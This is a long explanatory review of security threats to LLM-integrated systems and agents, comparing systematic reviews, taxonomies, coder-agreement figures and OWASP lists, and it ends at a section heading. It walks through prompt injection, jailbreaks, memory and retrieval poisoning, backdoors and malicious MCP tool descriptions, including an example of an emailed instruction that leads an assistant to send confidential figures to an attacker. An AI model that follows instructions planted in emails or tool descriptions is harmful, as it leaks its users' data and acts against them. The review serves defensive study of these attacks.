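# Threats to LLM-integrated systems and their mitigations: what systematic reviews have found

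## LLM-integrated systems and the three layers at which they are attacked

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text by predicting one small piece, called a token, at a time. Its developers fit its billions of numerical weights to a huge body of writing. An LLM-integrated system is software that combines such a model with interfaces, data stores, tools and infrastructure. Companies build these systems to answer customers, write code and, increasingly, act on behalf of their staff. Many of them take in text from strangers while holding private data, which makes them worth attacking. Since 2024, security researchers have published a series of systematic reviews (literature reviews with a stated search, stated selection rules and a reported count at each stage) that try to list the threats and the mitigations. A mitigation, also called a "defence" or "safeguard", is any measure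 that makes an attack less likely or less harmful.

*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) divides systems in operation into chatbots, integrated applications and agents. The user of a plain chatbot types directly to the model and controls all of its input. In an integrated application, such as a shop page that summarises customer reviews, the surrounding software writes the model's input. In an agent, the model chooses steps and carries them out through tools. In the progression from chatbot to agent, people other than the user tend to supply more of the input, and a wrong output can cause harm beyond misleading a reader.

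### One request through a company assistant

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that can read their email, search company documents and send messages. A purchasing manager types: "Summarise this week's emails from our steel supplier, and tell the warehouse if the delivery date has changed."

The application puts other text before the manager's request and sends it all to the model as one run of text. It starts with a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, for example that company documents must stay inside the company. It then adds a description of each available tool and perhaps some notes from earlier sessions, which the assistant keeps in memory.

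The model first outputs a tool call, a line of structured text that names a function and its arguments, in this case a function that searches the mailbox. The tool is ordinary software that the application runs; the model only writes the call. The application appends the retrieved emails to the text, and the model writes another call to search the document store for the supply contract. Looking up documents and adding them to the model's input before it answers is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It lets a company change what the system can draw on without retraining the model.

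With the emails and the contract in its input, the model writes a third call, which sends the warehouse a message about the new date. A summary appears on the manager's screen. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which change something outside the system. The mailbox and document searches are retrieval, while sending a message is execution and is hard to undo.

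An outsider's text can enter this loop at several points. Anyone who knows the manager's address can send an email, and a supplier can send a PDF that an employee then files in the document store. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of attacking a model through retrieved text. It also describes web pages planted for a search to find, text that a user copies from an attacker's site and pastes in, and instructions that a human reader cannot see on the page.

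Attackers can also exploit the tools a model uses. Many developers connect models to outside tools and data through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A program called an MCP server supplies each tool's name and description, and the description becomes part of the model's input. Whoever writes the server can therefore add text to that input as well as run code. Outside code also arrives in software packages and in model files from public repositories, and some of these model files can carry malware that runs when someone loads the model. An attacker can also tamper with training data, for instance by buying some of the web domains on a dataset's list and replacing their content. LLM-integrated systems also remain exposed to older kinds of attack. Of the eleven attack strategies that Moia and colleagues describe, at least seven, including stolen credentials and dishonest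 insiders, would work against software with no model in it.

Malicious text can cause harm days after it enters a system. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) divides an attack on an agent into six stages: an attacker inserts the material; the agent encounters it; the model treats it as an instruction, as evidence or as an authority; a harmful action follows; the effect persists or spreads; and defenders detect it, contain it and recover. For example, an email on Monday might tell the assistant to remember a new address for price enquiries, and the assistant saves it to memory. When the manager requests a quotation on Thursday, the assistant sends confidential figures to the attacker. A filter that inspects only Thursday's emails would miss the malicious instruction.

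Kim and colleagues argue that this kind of flexibility weakens security. A simple chatbot has one attack path, from the user's input to the model's output. The company assistant takes in arbitrary outside text, accesses sensitive records, chooses its own sequence of steps, acts on the world and keeps memories between sessions. These abilities are useful, but each adds attack paths.

### Data, model and service

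The data layer is everything the model learns from or looks up: training data, fine-tuning data (used to train the model further for a particular task), retrieval stores, memory and user feedback. The model layer is the model's weights and behaviour, along with the training and text filters meant to control that behaviour. The service layer is the application, tools, permissions, interfaces, software packages, hardware and people around the model.

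| Part of the assistant | Layer | An outsider's way in |
|---|---|---|
| Training and fine-tuning data | Data | Planted web pages, tampered datasets |
| Contents of the mailbox and document store | Data | An email, a supplier's file |
| Memory and user feedback | Data | A note saved from a malicious email, dishonest ratings |
| Model weights | Model | A tampered model in a public repository |
| System prompt, safety training, text filters | Model | Wording that gets past them |
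| Application code, tools, MCP servers | Service | A malicious package or tool description |
| Permissions and login credentials | Service | Stolen passwords, rights wider than the job needs |
| User interface | Service | Text that the user pastes in |
| Servers, chips and staff | Service | Unpatched software, bribery, physical access |

Some of these placements are judgement calls. The contents of the mailbox count as data, while the tool that fetches them belongs to the service layer, because cleaning up what strangers write is a different job from restricting what the assistant may do with it. The system prompt belongs to the model layer, even though an application developer writes it, because it works only by influencing the model's output and no other software enforces it. Moia and colleagues treat infrastructure and the rest of the system as separate targets, but the service layer includes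 both.

A single attack can cross all three layers. For example, a malicious email enters at the data layer, the model follows its instructions and makes a tool call, and the service sends a message to an outside address. The company could screen the email, train the model to ignore instructions in emails, or block the tool from writing to outside addresses. Each mitigation is classified by the layer where it acts, which may not be the layer where the attacker got in.

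### The basic attacks

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it into the system and indirect when it arrives in content the system reads, such as an email or web page. A jailbreak is input that makes a model produce what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Moia and colleagues note that the literature often uses "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, and the two do overlap, since injected text can contain a jailbreak. The typical cases differ in who is harmed. An employee who coaxes the company assistant into writing malware has jailbroken it by getting past the developer's rules. If a stranger's email makes the assistant forward a contract, the employee is the victim, and the developer may have wanted the assistant to forward contracts when its user asked.

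In this reference, poisoning means planting false or malicious material in the data a model learns from, retrieves or remembers. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) use the word only for the training stage in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Moia and colleagues also apply it to retrieval stores, and Truong-Le and colleagues apply it to both retrieval stores and memory. A false price list planted in the document store is poisoning, and it can mislead the assistant without containing any instructions. A planted file that tells the assistant to email the price list to a stranger is both poisoning and prompt injection.

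A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as a rare phrase, is present. An attacker can create one by poisoning training data, or by altering a model's weights and offering the model for download. Because the trigger is rare, the model can behave normally in everyday use and in most tests.

Security specialists group the aims of these attacks under confidentiality, integrity and availability. For the company assistant, confidentiality fails when the contract leaks. Integrity fails when the warehouse receives a false delivery date. Availability fails when a planted instruction makes the assistant do long, pointless work that keeps staff from using it and increases the bill. Vassilev and colleagues treat misuse, where attackers want forbidden output from the model, as a separate aim, while Moia and colleagues count it under integrity.

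### Instructions and data in one stream

A web shop might look up customers with commands in SQL, a database language, and build each command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into the name field. A visitor can then type a fragment of SQL, and the database will run it. This attack is called SQL injection, and parameterised queries reliably prevent it. The program sends the command with a placeholder and sends the visitor's text separately as the placeholder's value. The database has already determined which words are commands, so it treats anything the visitor types as data.

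Current LLMs do not separate instructions from data. A developer can put tags around a supplier's email and write in the system prompt that everything between the tags is data. But the tags and the warning are also text, and the model processes them with the user's request and the email as one sequence of tokens. Whether a sentence in the email works as an instruction depends on learned patterns rather than a fixed rule. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses of LLM applications to this lack of separate channels and liken the flaw to SQL injection.

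A model's failure to separate instructions from data can cause trouble even without an attacker. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) simulated an email client with a version of Microsoft's Phi-3 model. The system prompt said that the client should never act on requests found in emails, and the user wanted only a summary. One email, a friendly note about a team event, asked its recipient to send a confirmation, and the model issued the call to send it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not address such a case, because the request was harmless and should have been ignored only because it came from an email.

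Zverev and colleagues turned the idea into a definition. They treat a model as a function *g* with one argument for instructions and another for data. Take a task *s*, some data *d* and a probe *x*, which is a small extra instruction. The separation score compares the model's outputs when the probe sits in the data with its outputs when the probe sits in the instructions:

$$\operatorname{sep}(g)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)}\left[\mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\,x+d),\;g(s+x,\,d)\big)\right]$$

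Here $\mathcal{D}$ measures how far apart two distributions of outputs are, the plus sign joins two texts, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over many examples. The score is high for a model that keeps its channels apart, because it carries out the probe in one position and only processes it in the other. If a model simply joins its two arguments into one text, it receives the same string both times and scores zero.

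Nobody can compute this score exactly for a real model, so the researchers estimate it by checking whether the answer contains a word that shows the model carried out the probe. In one example, the task is to judge the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, and the probe is "Tell me what a group of crows is called." If the answer contains "murder", the model has carried out the probe. The researchers take the cases where the word appears when the probe is in the instructions, and calculate the share of them in which the word is absent when the probe is in the data instead. None of the models that Zverev and colleagues tested separated instructions from data well. The probes are plain questions, not optimized as attacks, so even a high score would not show that a model can withstand a determined attacker.

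How far prompt injection resembles SQL injection is disputed. David C calls the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. The post grants that the two look alike. A job applicant who hides "approve this CV" in a CV, for example, gets data to act as an instruction. But it argues that the fix for SQL injection does not carry over to LLMs. A database handles commands and values differently, and parameterised queries enforce that difference, whereas an LLM only predicts the next token. Training a model to prioritise some text, or marking other text as data, tries to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper with privileges whom someone with fewer privileges can trick into using them.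 The post advises limiting what the model can do, because prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

Zverev and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson from the same history. They cite SQL injection, and the marking of computer memory as non-executable, as precedents for a route that LLM research might take, starting with a formal definition. Their position is close to David C's, whose argument rests on how current models work and does not prove that nobody can build one with separate channels. But a company that deploys an assistant today is still buying a model with this confusion built in.

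### Threats, vulnerabilities, incidents and grades

A threat is a way someone could do harm. For example, an outsider could email instructions to the assistant. A vulnerability is a weakness in a particular system that lets the threat succeed, such as a release of the assistant that emails outside addresses without asking anyone. Public catalogues, the best known being Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), assign numbers to such weaknesses. An incident is a specific event, in this case one in which somebody sent the email and the contract left the company.

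When Moia and colleagues rate the severity of a threat, they assume that the target has a matching vulnerability. A high rating therefore describes how serious the attack would be where that vulnerability exists. It doesn't indicate whether a particular company's product is vulnerable or how many attackers have tried to exploit the weakness. Reviews can list threats that nobody has carried out, and a product can have a vulnerability for years without an incident.

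To compare mitigations, this reference uses four grades of its own. A mitigation is *established* if it is in ordinary use and tests have shown that it stops the core mechanism of the attack, even against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the mitigation under test. The parameterised query would earn this grade against SQL injection. A mitigation is *partial* if it has produced a measured reduction but has known gaps. For example, a filter may lower the attack success rate (the share of test attempts in which the attacker reaches their goal) on familiar injections but let reworded ones through. A mitigation is *untested* if it has been proposed but not tested, and *absent* means that no mitigation for the threat was found.

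Truong-Le and colleagues use similar terms differently. They rate a safeguard strong, partial or limited against a given attack, or mark the pair as not evaluated. A strong safeguard must leave few attacks successful under the test's assumptions. This report's "established" mitigations must also be in ordinary use and hold up against adaptive attacks, so a safeguard they rate strong may be only partial here.

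## How the reviews find, select and code studies

Unlike an ordinary literature survey, which covers whatever its authors know and think important, a systematic review reports its search, selection rules and counts. A reader who doubts the result can therefore see where a study might have dropped out. Reviewers also code the studies they keep, recording the same facts about each one, such as what the attacker can access or which component the attack targets, so that they can compare and count them.

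Security researchers borrowed the systematic review from other fields. *Security Risks of Large Language Models* (Diaz Parra, 2026) follows PRISMA 2020, a reporting standard from medicine, and selects 45 journal articles from 396 records. *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems* (Karagjaur, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, follows guidelines that Barbara Kitchenham developed for software engineering. Such standards cover what reviewers should decide and report, but reviewers still choose the databases, search terms and exclusions, which affect the result considerably.

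### From 2,217 records to 198 papers

Moia and colleagues started with 2,217 records, removed 214 duplicates, and screened the other 2,003. Screening, which normally means a quick judgement from the title and abstract, eliminated 1,567 papers. The team read the remaining 436 in full and kept the 156 that dealt with an attack or a mitigation. They then added 42 papers found through citations, a technique known as snowballing, for a total of 198.

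The reviewers excluded about 92% of the unique records their search returned, which is normal for a broad search. A query that pairs "LLM" with "attack", for example, also returns papers from the large literature on using language models to detect malware.

The 42 additions make up 21% of the final collection, so the search missed at least a fifth of the papers that the reviewers considered relevant. Inconsistent vocabulary is a likely reason, since one team can call an attack "tool poisoning" while another calls it "indirect prompt injection". Snowballing helps, but it favours work that other researchers have already cited, so both methods can miss a new paper that uses unusual terms.

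The procedure also doesn't cover all the mitigations in the review. Moia and colleagues describe their list as non-exhaustive. It combines techniques from the literature with those that security specialists consider most effective, and it draws on guidance from US government bodies. A mitigation can therefore appear on the list because experts recommend it, even if no study has tested it.

### Two reviews of agents

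Kim and colleagues defined the parts of an agent and the ways its design can vary before searching for material from 2023 to October 2025. Their keywords included general terms such as "agent security", named risks such as memory poisoning, individual components such as tools, and older security ideas such as isolation. They manually excluded work on standalone models. Of the remaining 128 papers, 51 present attack methods, 60 present defence methods, and 17 address both or offer case studies.

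The survey doesn't report how many papers the initial search found or how many were rejected at each stage, so readers can't tell how much the collection leaves out. By the strict definition of a systematic review, which requires a count at every stage, this is a well-organised survey with a systematic search rather than a full systematic review.

Truong-Le and colleagues searched Google Scholar and the preprint server arXiv, followed citations in both directions, and added security advisories, vulnerability records and incident reports. Their cutoff was July 2026. They kept 98 of 186 candidate sources (53%), whereas Moia and colleagues kept only 8% of their unique records before following citations. The difference might suggest that Truong-Le's team searched more precisely or judged sources more leniently.

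Neither conclusion follows, because the two counts begin at different points. The 186 sources are those Truong-Le and colleagues had already collected from the search engine results, and there is no count of the results judged not worth collecting.

The reviewers' collection is uneven across search topics. The broad search on attacks against agents found 71 candidates, of which they kept 34. A search on agent skills (packages of instructions and code that extend an agent) and software supply chains found 50, of which they kept 19. They kept all eight candidates on browser, coding and computer-use agents. They assigned each source to the topic that fitted it best, so that the numbers would add up.

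Their eligibility rules exclude much of what Moia and colleagues include, so the two reviews sample different populations of attacks even though their subjects overlap. An attack must affect, or aim to affect, what an agent does beyond producing an undesirable text response. A jailbreak that only makes a chatbot write something offensive doesn't qualify.

### Smaller reviews and their filters

Karagjaur's thesis shows how much search settings can affect which papers a review includes. In the IEEE digital library, the query covered all parts of each paper and returned 137 records. In three other libraries, narrower queries covered only titles and returned 67, nine and seven. IEEE supplied 26 of the 45 papers in the review. Papers published elsewhere had a smaller chance of inclusion, regardless of their quality.

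The thesis is also broad in subject, covering attacks on machine learning in general and then applying them to LLMs. In one of its backdoor examples, an attacker blends patterned noise into the training pictures for an image recognition model. The idea may carry over to text, but an experiment on images can't establish that.

De Maio, Di Gisi and colleagues (2025) chose the topics of *A Lifecycle-Oriented Survey of Emerging Threats and Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* by looking for gaps in four earlier surveys. They listed 17 vulnerabilities and examined eight in depth, but they state the rule for choosing the eight in two ways. According to the abstract, they examine a vulnerability in depth if at least three of the four surveys omit it. According to the methods section, they treat a vulnerability only briefly if at least three surveys cover it. These rules disagree about any vulnerability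 that exactly two surveys cover.

Another problem with treating gaps in surveys as gaps in research is that surveys can miss well-studied topics. Among the eight supposedly neglected vulnerabilities, De Maio and colleagues found the most papers on model misuse and hallucination. Many researchers had studied these two subjects, even if the four surveys did not cover them.

| Review | Scope | Period or date | Sources kept | Unit of analysis |
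|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moia and colleagues | LLM systems in development and operation | Published September 2025 | 198 papers | Threat |
| Kim and colleagues | Agents | 2023 to October 2025 | 128 papers | Attack or defence method |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Malicious attacks on agents | To July 2026 | 98 papers, advisories and reports | Attack, separated by mechanism and path |
| Diaz Parra | Risks to organisations that use LLMs | Published 2026 | 45 journal articles | Journal article |
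| De Maio and colleagues | Vulnerabilities over a model's life cycle | 2021 to 2025 | 66 papers, mostly peer-reviewed | Vulnerability |
| Karagjaur | Attacks on AI systems, applied to LLMs | Search in February to April 2024 | 45 sources | Attack type |

These reviews can't be ranked by how many threats they found, because they differ in what they count as a separate entry. Moia and colleagues list 52 threats, and Truong-Le and colleagues list 284 attacks. Moia and colleagues give separate entries to jailbreaks that disguise a request and jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Truong-Le and colleagues separate two attacks when the attacker needs different access, inserts the material at a different point or relies on a different event to activate it, but not when only the wording differs.

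### How far two coders agree

Coding takes judgement, so careful reviewers have two people code the same material independently. The simplest comparison is the share of cases in which they agree. But two people who assign categories at random will sometimes agree by luck, particularly if one category is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if each coder assigned categories at random but used each one as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

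Truong-Le and colleagues had two coders classify 159 attacks, and the coders agreed on 125 of them (78.62%). Kappa was 0.75, which is respectable for a scheme with eight classes and implies that chance alone would have produced about 15% agreement.

The two coders agreed much less on a safeguard's enforcement target, meaning the component, action or state that it directly protects. After reading the same sources, they agreed on 63 of 154 safeguards (40.91%), with a kappa of 0.37. Any claim based on such records that most mitigations act on the model, or on its tools, is therefore uncertain.

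Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every case falls into one category. The coders also recorded whether each of the 98 sources had an empirical component, and agreed on 98.98% of them, yet kappa was about zero. This could happen if, for example, one coder marked all 98 sources "yes" and the other marked 97 "yes". They would agree on 97 of 98, but chance agreement would also be 97 of 98, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would be zero. In a case like this, a low kappa is little evidence of how well the coders did, because there are too few "no" answers to test whether they could tell the categories apart.

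A larger problem is that the two coders often identified different attacks. One identified 280 and the other 251, but only 164 of their 367 distinct identifiers (45%) appeared in both lists. The kappa of 0.75 covers only the shared attacks for which both coders had recorded a class. They agreed on the class of 125 shared attacks, about a third of the 367.

Safeguards fared no better. One coder recorded 412 and the other 218, and they had 172 in common.

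Some of this mismatch comes from how the coders divided the material. If a paper describes hiding instructions in a web page and in an email, one coder might record two attacks and the other might record one. Truong-Le and colleagues had rules for such cases, and a third person, the resolver, settled differences by going back to the sources. The final dataset has 284 attacks and 452 safeguards, more of each than either coder recorded alone. It is consistent, but another team applying the same rules could easily get different totals. The researchers acknowledge that their agreement figures don't capture disagreements about finding, splitting or merging records.

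In one of their worked examples, two coders reasonably disagreed about a source describing a backdoor that takes effect when an agent uses a tool. One filed it under attacks on tools, because the damage appears there, and the other filed it under backdoors. The resolver chose backdoors, following the rule that attacks are classified by their cause.

The coders also disagreed about a defence that retrains a compromised model on clean data. One recorded it as a new measure tested by its inventors, and the other as an existing measure tested independently. The resolver accepted the second coding. The backdoor remained effective in that test. The distinction matters for weighing evidence because inventors have more reason than outsiders to choose conditions in which their defence does well.

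Truong-Le and colleagues deserve credit for publishing these figures. Karagjaur's review is a sole-authored thesis with no second coder, so it has no kappa, and its coding may look more consistent than it is.

### Paper counts measure attention

Of the papers Truong-Le and colleagues reviewed, 38 cover prompt injection and related hijacking, and four cover the manipulation of an agent's goals and plans. The researchers warn that these counts describe the literature they reviewed, not how often attacks happen or how much risk they pose.

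Researchers choose subjects for reasons that may not matter to attackers. De Maio and colleagues found 39 papers on the inference phase, when a model answers requests, compared with 18 on training and ten on deployment. They suggest that heavy computing requirements discourage work on training. A researcher with access to a chatbot can study jailbreaks in an afternoon, but a realistic study of poisoned pretraining requires a training run. This difference would skew the number of papers even if attackers used both methods equally often.

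The ranking of attack categories can also depend on whether papers or individual attacks are counted. In Truong-Le's collection, prompt injection leads attacks on tools by 38 to 21 when counting papers, but attacks on tools lead by 70 to 57 when counting individual attacks. Several of those attacks can come from the same paper, so they are not independent observations, and an author who describes many variations can raise a category's rank even if no additional attacks have occurred in the world.

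Of the 52 threats that Moia and colleagues list, 19 are supported by a single cited work. They cite 25 works for model poisoning but only one for theft of API keys, the secret codes that give software access to a paid model. These counts don't measure how often the attacks happen. Key theft is an old and familiar crime, so machine-learning researchers may have little to publish about it.

Agreement among reviews is not independent confirmation. Kim and colleagues searched for terms that included the risks defined by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security problems. Karagjaur treats the OWASP list for LLMs as a primary source, and Moia and colleagues map their threats to it. If all three include a threat, the influence of that list may account for much of the agreement. A search built around the list is also less likely to find threats missing from it.

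Estimating how often attacks occur requires knowing how many systems are in use and how many are attacked over a given period. A collection of papers provides neither number, but it can support more modest conclusions. A single well-documented experiment shows that an attack is possible under the stated conditions, and a category with very few papers is a reason for researchers to study it more. Deployment, with ten papers, is one such category, and it matters because companies encounter these problems during deployment.

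### Preprints, judgement and delay

Reviewers have to decide whether to include work that has not been peer-reviewed. Diaz Parra includes only peer-reviewed journal articles, which also excludes papers that have appeared only at conferences. Computer security researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, and the four security venues that Kim and colleagues name as priorities (USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, CCS and NDSS) are all conferences.

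Kim and colleagues and Truong-Le and colleagues also accept preprints and technical reports. This lets them include recent attacks and disclosures that may never reach a journal, but some of the results may not have been independently checked. Truong-Le and colleagues handle this sensibly by recording whether an attack occurred in the wild, worked in a test environment or has only been described in theory. Even a review limited to peer-reviewed papers would be biased towards successful attacks, because researchers find it easier to publish an attack that works than one that fails.

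Quality filters are often less precise than the rest of the method. Kim and colleagues favour "high-impact" preprints without giving a threshold for impact. De Maio and colleagues generally exclude papers without peer review but keep a few for their relevance or citations. Citations take time to accumulate, so this exception tends to favour older work. Karagjaur excludes papers that are shorter than ten pages or not free to read, then restores one that broke a rule but suited the topic. Each decision is defensible, but together they make it unlikely that a second team would select the same papers.

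The delay between searching and publishing is harder to guard against. Karagjaur submitted the thesis in 2025 but finished searching in April 2024. Anthropic published MCP, the standard that connects models to tools, in November 2024, so the search could not have found studies of malicious MCP servers. Attacks on tools and MCP are now the largest group in Truong-Le's dataset. The survey by Kim and colleagues appeared in March 2026, five months after its search period ended. Of the 51 works in the reference list of Truong-Le and colleagues, 19 are dated 2026.

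A search that ends partway through a year can also create a false trend. De Maio and colleagues found two relevant papers from 2021 and 31 from 2024, then fewer from 2025. They attribute the fall to having searched before the year was over, so it is not evidence that interest declined.

The reviews also contain small inconsistencies. De Maio and colleagues report 66 papers, but their counts for the three phases add up to 67, perhaps because one paper belongs to two phases. Karagjaur's abstract describes the 45 sources as a mixture of peer-reviewed and grey literature (material published outside academic channels), although all 45 came from the four academic libraries.

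Moia and colleagues refer to threats I47 and I50 in their discussion of mitigations, but the tables in the September 2025 version end at I28. The two numbers are probably left over from an earlier draft. I50 is almost certainly I03, the poisoning of fine-tuning data, because the work they cite on defending against I50 appears beside I03 in the tables. I47 is harder to identify. The passage concerns model files that run malicious code when someone loads them, and the closest match is I05, the exploitation of a model's software dependencies. The mismatch doesn't undermine the underlying studies, but a security team matching defences to threats by number would find no entry for I47 or I50.

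## How the reviews classify threats

Reviewers can classify attacks by the damage they do, the access an attacker needs, or the mechanism that makes them work. The choice determines which attacks are grouped together, and it can influence who in a company is responsible for stopping them.

### Sorting by damage and target

Moia and colleagues classify each of their 52 threats by the main kind of damage it does. Of these, 28 damage integrity, 17 confidentiality and seven availability. Six threats arise while a company is building the system, and the other 46 once it is in operation.

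They divide each kind of damage further. An attacker can breach confidentiality by extracting data directly or by inferring it, for example by working out whether a particular record was in the training data. Integrity covers infected data, compromised third-party software, malicious prompts and tampering with hardware. Attacks on availability either make the system's answers useless or use up its resources.

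Each threat also has a target, which Moia and colleagues define as the main element defenders should concentrate on. The target is the model for 35 threats, the surrounding LLM system for nine, the infrastructure for five and data for three. Taken literally, this makes whoever maintains the model responsible for defending against two-thirds of the threats in the catalogue.

Some of these assignments are debatable. In a prompt-to-SQL injection, an attacker's text leads the model to write a harmful database command. Moia and colleagues name the model as the target, although the application could refuse to run the command. They also name the model as the target when users submit dishonest feedback, although that feedback does its damage as later training data.

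A further label records which of eleven strategies the attacker uses: direct prompts, indirect prompts, supply-chain compromise, poisoning, insiders, known vulnerabilities, stolen credentials, weak or misconfigured security mechanisms, reverse engineering, malware and side channels (leaks through timing, power use or other traces of a running system). One threat can involve several strategies. The insider category includes employees who introduce a weakness by mistake, so it covers some cases with no attacker.

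### Sorting by access and mechanism

Kim and colleagues first classify threats by what the attacker can access when the attack runs. An external adversary can't communicate with the agent but can change things it will encounter, such as web pages and tools. A user-level adversary can put text into the agent's input. An internal adversary can access the agent's internal components, which is the strongest assumption about access and, in their view, the least practical.

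Three types of adversary use six attack vectors. External adversaries use indirect prompt injection, poisoned tools or malicious data that contains no instructions, such as a false value for a payment. User-level adversaries use direct prompt injection. Internal adversaries poison the model or its memory.

Kim and colleagues distinguish these routes from seven risks, which form a rough chain. An agent has many untrusted interfaces, and material from them can make the model follow the wrong instructions, pass data where it shouldn't go or act on its own mistakes. The results are leaked data, unauthorised actions or corrupted data, and drained resources. The distinction is useful because several routes can lead to the same leak. However, Kim and colleagues claim that all six routes can make a model follow the wrong instructions, yet they define one of them as data without instructions.

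Truong-Le and colleagues sort by the mechanism that decides whether the attack works, and each of their 284 attacks gets exactly one class.

| Class | Attacks | What puts an attack in this class |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, MCP and actions | 70 | The attacker manipulates a tool's interface, such as its description |
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | 57 | The agent treats data as instructions |
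| Agent skills and supply chain | 51 | The attack needs a compromised skill, package or other reusable component |
| Memory and RAG poisoning | 34 | The attack can't work without poisoned memory or retrieval content |
| Computer-use and coding agents | 24 | The attack exploits the agent's power to run code or operate a computer |
| Backdoors | 19 | A trigger activates behaviour that the attacker implanted earlier |
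| Multi-agent attacks | 18 | The compromise depends on agents interacting with one another |
| Goal, task and planning manipulation | 11 | The attacker changes the agent's goals, task state or plan |

Separate fields record other facts, such as where the material enters and what the attacker wants, so a reader can still find every attack that leaks data, whatever its class.

The boundaries between classes affect the ranking. Instructions hidden in a tool's description exploit the same confusion between instructions and data as those hidden in an email, but Truong-Le and colleagues class them under tools because the attacker manipulated the tool's interface. In 33 attacks, the malicious content enters through a tool's description or schema and takes effect when the agent selects or calls the tool. If another team moved seven attacks from the tools class to prompt injection, prompt injection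 would become the largest class, with 64 attacks to 63 for tools.

### Lists written for practitioners

Companies are more likely to encounter the OWASP lists than any academic taxonomy. OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August, drawing on hundreds of contributors and, it reports, thousands of real incidents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists prompt injection first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. Supply-chain risks are fourth, and the poisoning of data and models is fifth. The other five, in order, are unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and improper handling of the model's output. "Excessive agency" means that a system has more freedom or more permissions than its job requires. Embeddings are lists of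 numbers that many retrieval stores use to match documents to questions.

Excessive agency has moved up from sixth place in the 2025 edition, which OWASP presented in slides that NIST hosts. "System prompt leakage" is no longer listed, and "hidden context exposure" appears to be its broader replacement.

The ranking reflects more than the number of incidents. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, an article by the security vendor Invicti, reports that prompt injection stays first despite few recorded incidents, and that OWASP attributes the low number to a "defense effect". The ten entries also mix causes with outcomes. Prompt injection is a cause, information disclosure is an outcome, and excessive agency is a design fault that makes other attacks worse, so a single incident can fit all three.

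OWASP (2025) released a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025 and wrote its entries in response to incidents. Agent goal hijack is first on the list. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a page from a foundation for open-source software in finance, also lists supply-chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, and exploitation of people's trust in agents. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here*, which also describes the company's own security products, lists tool misuse and abuse of identity or privilege.

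Two other schemes are common reference points. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues groups attacks on generative models by the attacker's aim. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' tactics, techniques and procedures against AI systems. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at one step, such as getting into a system or taking data out, and a technique is a way of doing it. ATLAS can therefore describe a single attack as a sequence of entries.

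Moia and colleagues objected in 2025 that both schemes give only limited coverage of the system around the model, though both are open to revision. The 2026 OWASP list maps its entries to NIST and ATLAS, so a company can at least translate between them.

### The schemes on the three layers

The table below places each category at a layer according to its own scheme's sorting rule, so prompt injection appears at more than one layer. Kim and colleagues sort by the attacker's route, so they group indirect injection with the data that carries it. Truong-Le and colleagues sort by mechanism and group it with the model, which confuses data with instructions.

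| Scheme | Sorts by | Data layer | Model layer | Service layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moia and colleagues | Damage, target and strategy (targets shown) | Data (3 threats) | LLM (35) | LLM system (9), infrastructure (5) |
| Kim and colleagues | Attacker's access (vectors shown) | Indirect prompt injection, malicious data, memory poisoning | Direct prompt injection, model poisoning | Tool poisoning |
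| Truong-Le and colleagues | Decisive mechanism | Memory and RAG poisoning (34 attacks) | Prompt injection (57), backdoors (19), goal manipulation (11) | Tools (70), skills and supply chain (51), computer use and coding (24), multi-agent (18) |
| OWASP, LLM applications | Ranked risk | Data and model poisoning, vector and embedding weaknesses | Prompt injection, misinformation, hidden context exposure | Excessive agency, supply chain, unbounded consumption, improper output handling |
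| OWASP, agentic applications | Ranked risk | Memory and context poisoning | Agent goal hijack | Tool misuse, privilege abuse, supply chain, code execution, agent communication, human trust |
| NIST | Attacker's aim | Poisoned training data | Misuse through prompts | Limited coverage, according to Moia and colleagues |
| MITRE ATLAS | Step in an attack | Poisoning of training data | Prompt injection, jailbreaks | Supply-chain compromise |

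Several placements are approximate. OWASP's entry on sensitive information disclosure is missing because such disclosure can begin at any layer. Its entry on data and model poisoning spans two layers. Kim and colleagues count malicious software packages as malicious data, although packages belong to the service layer.

The two reviews that give counts differ on which layer has the most threats. Moia and colleagues place 67% of their threats at the model layer, whereas 57% of the attacks collected by Truong-Le and colleagues fall at the service layer. Much of this difference arises because Moia and colleagues list many ways to jailbreak a model, while Truong-Le and colleagues look specifically for attacks on tools, skills and packages. A company cannot use either percentage to decide how to divide its security budget.

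### One planted document under each scheme

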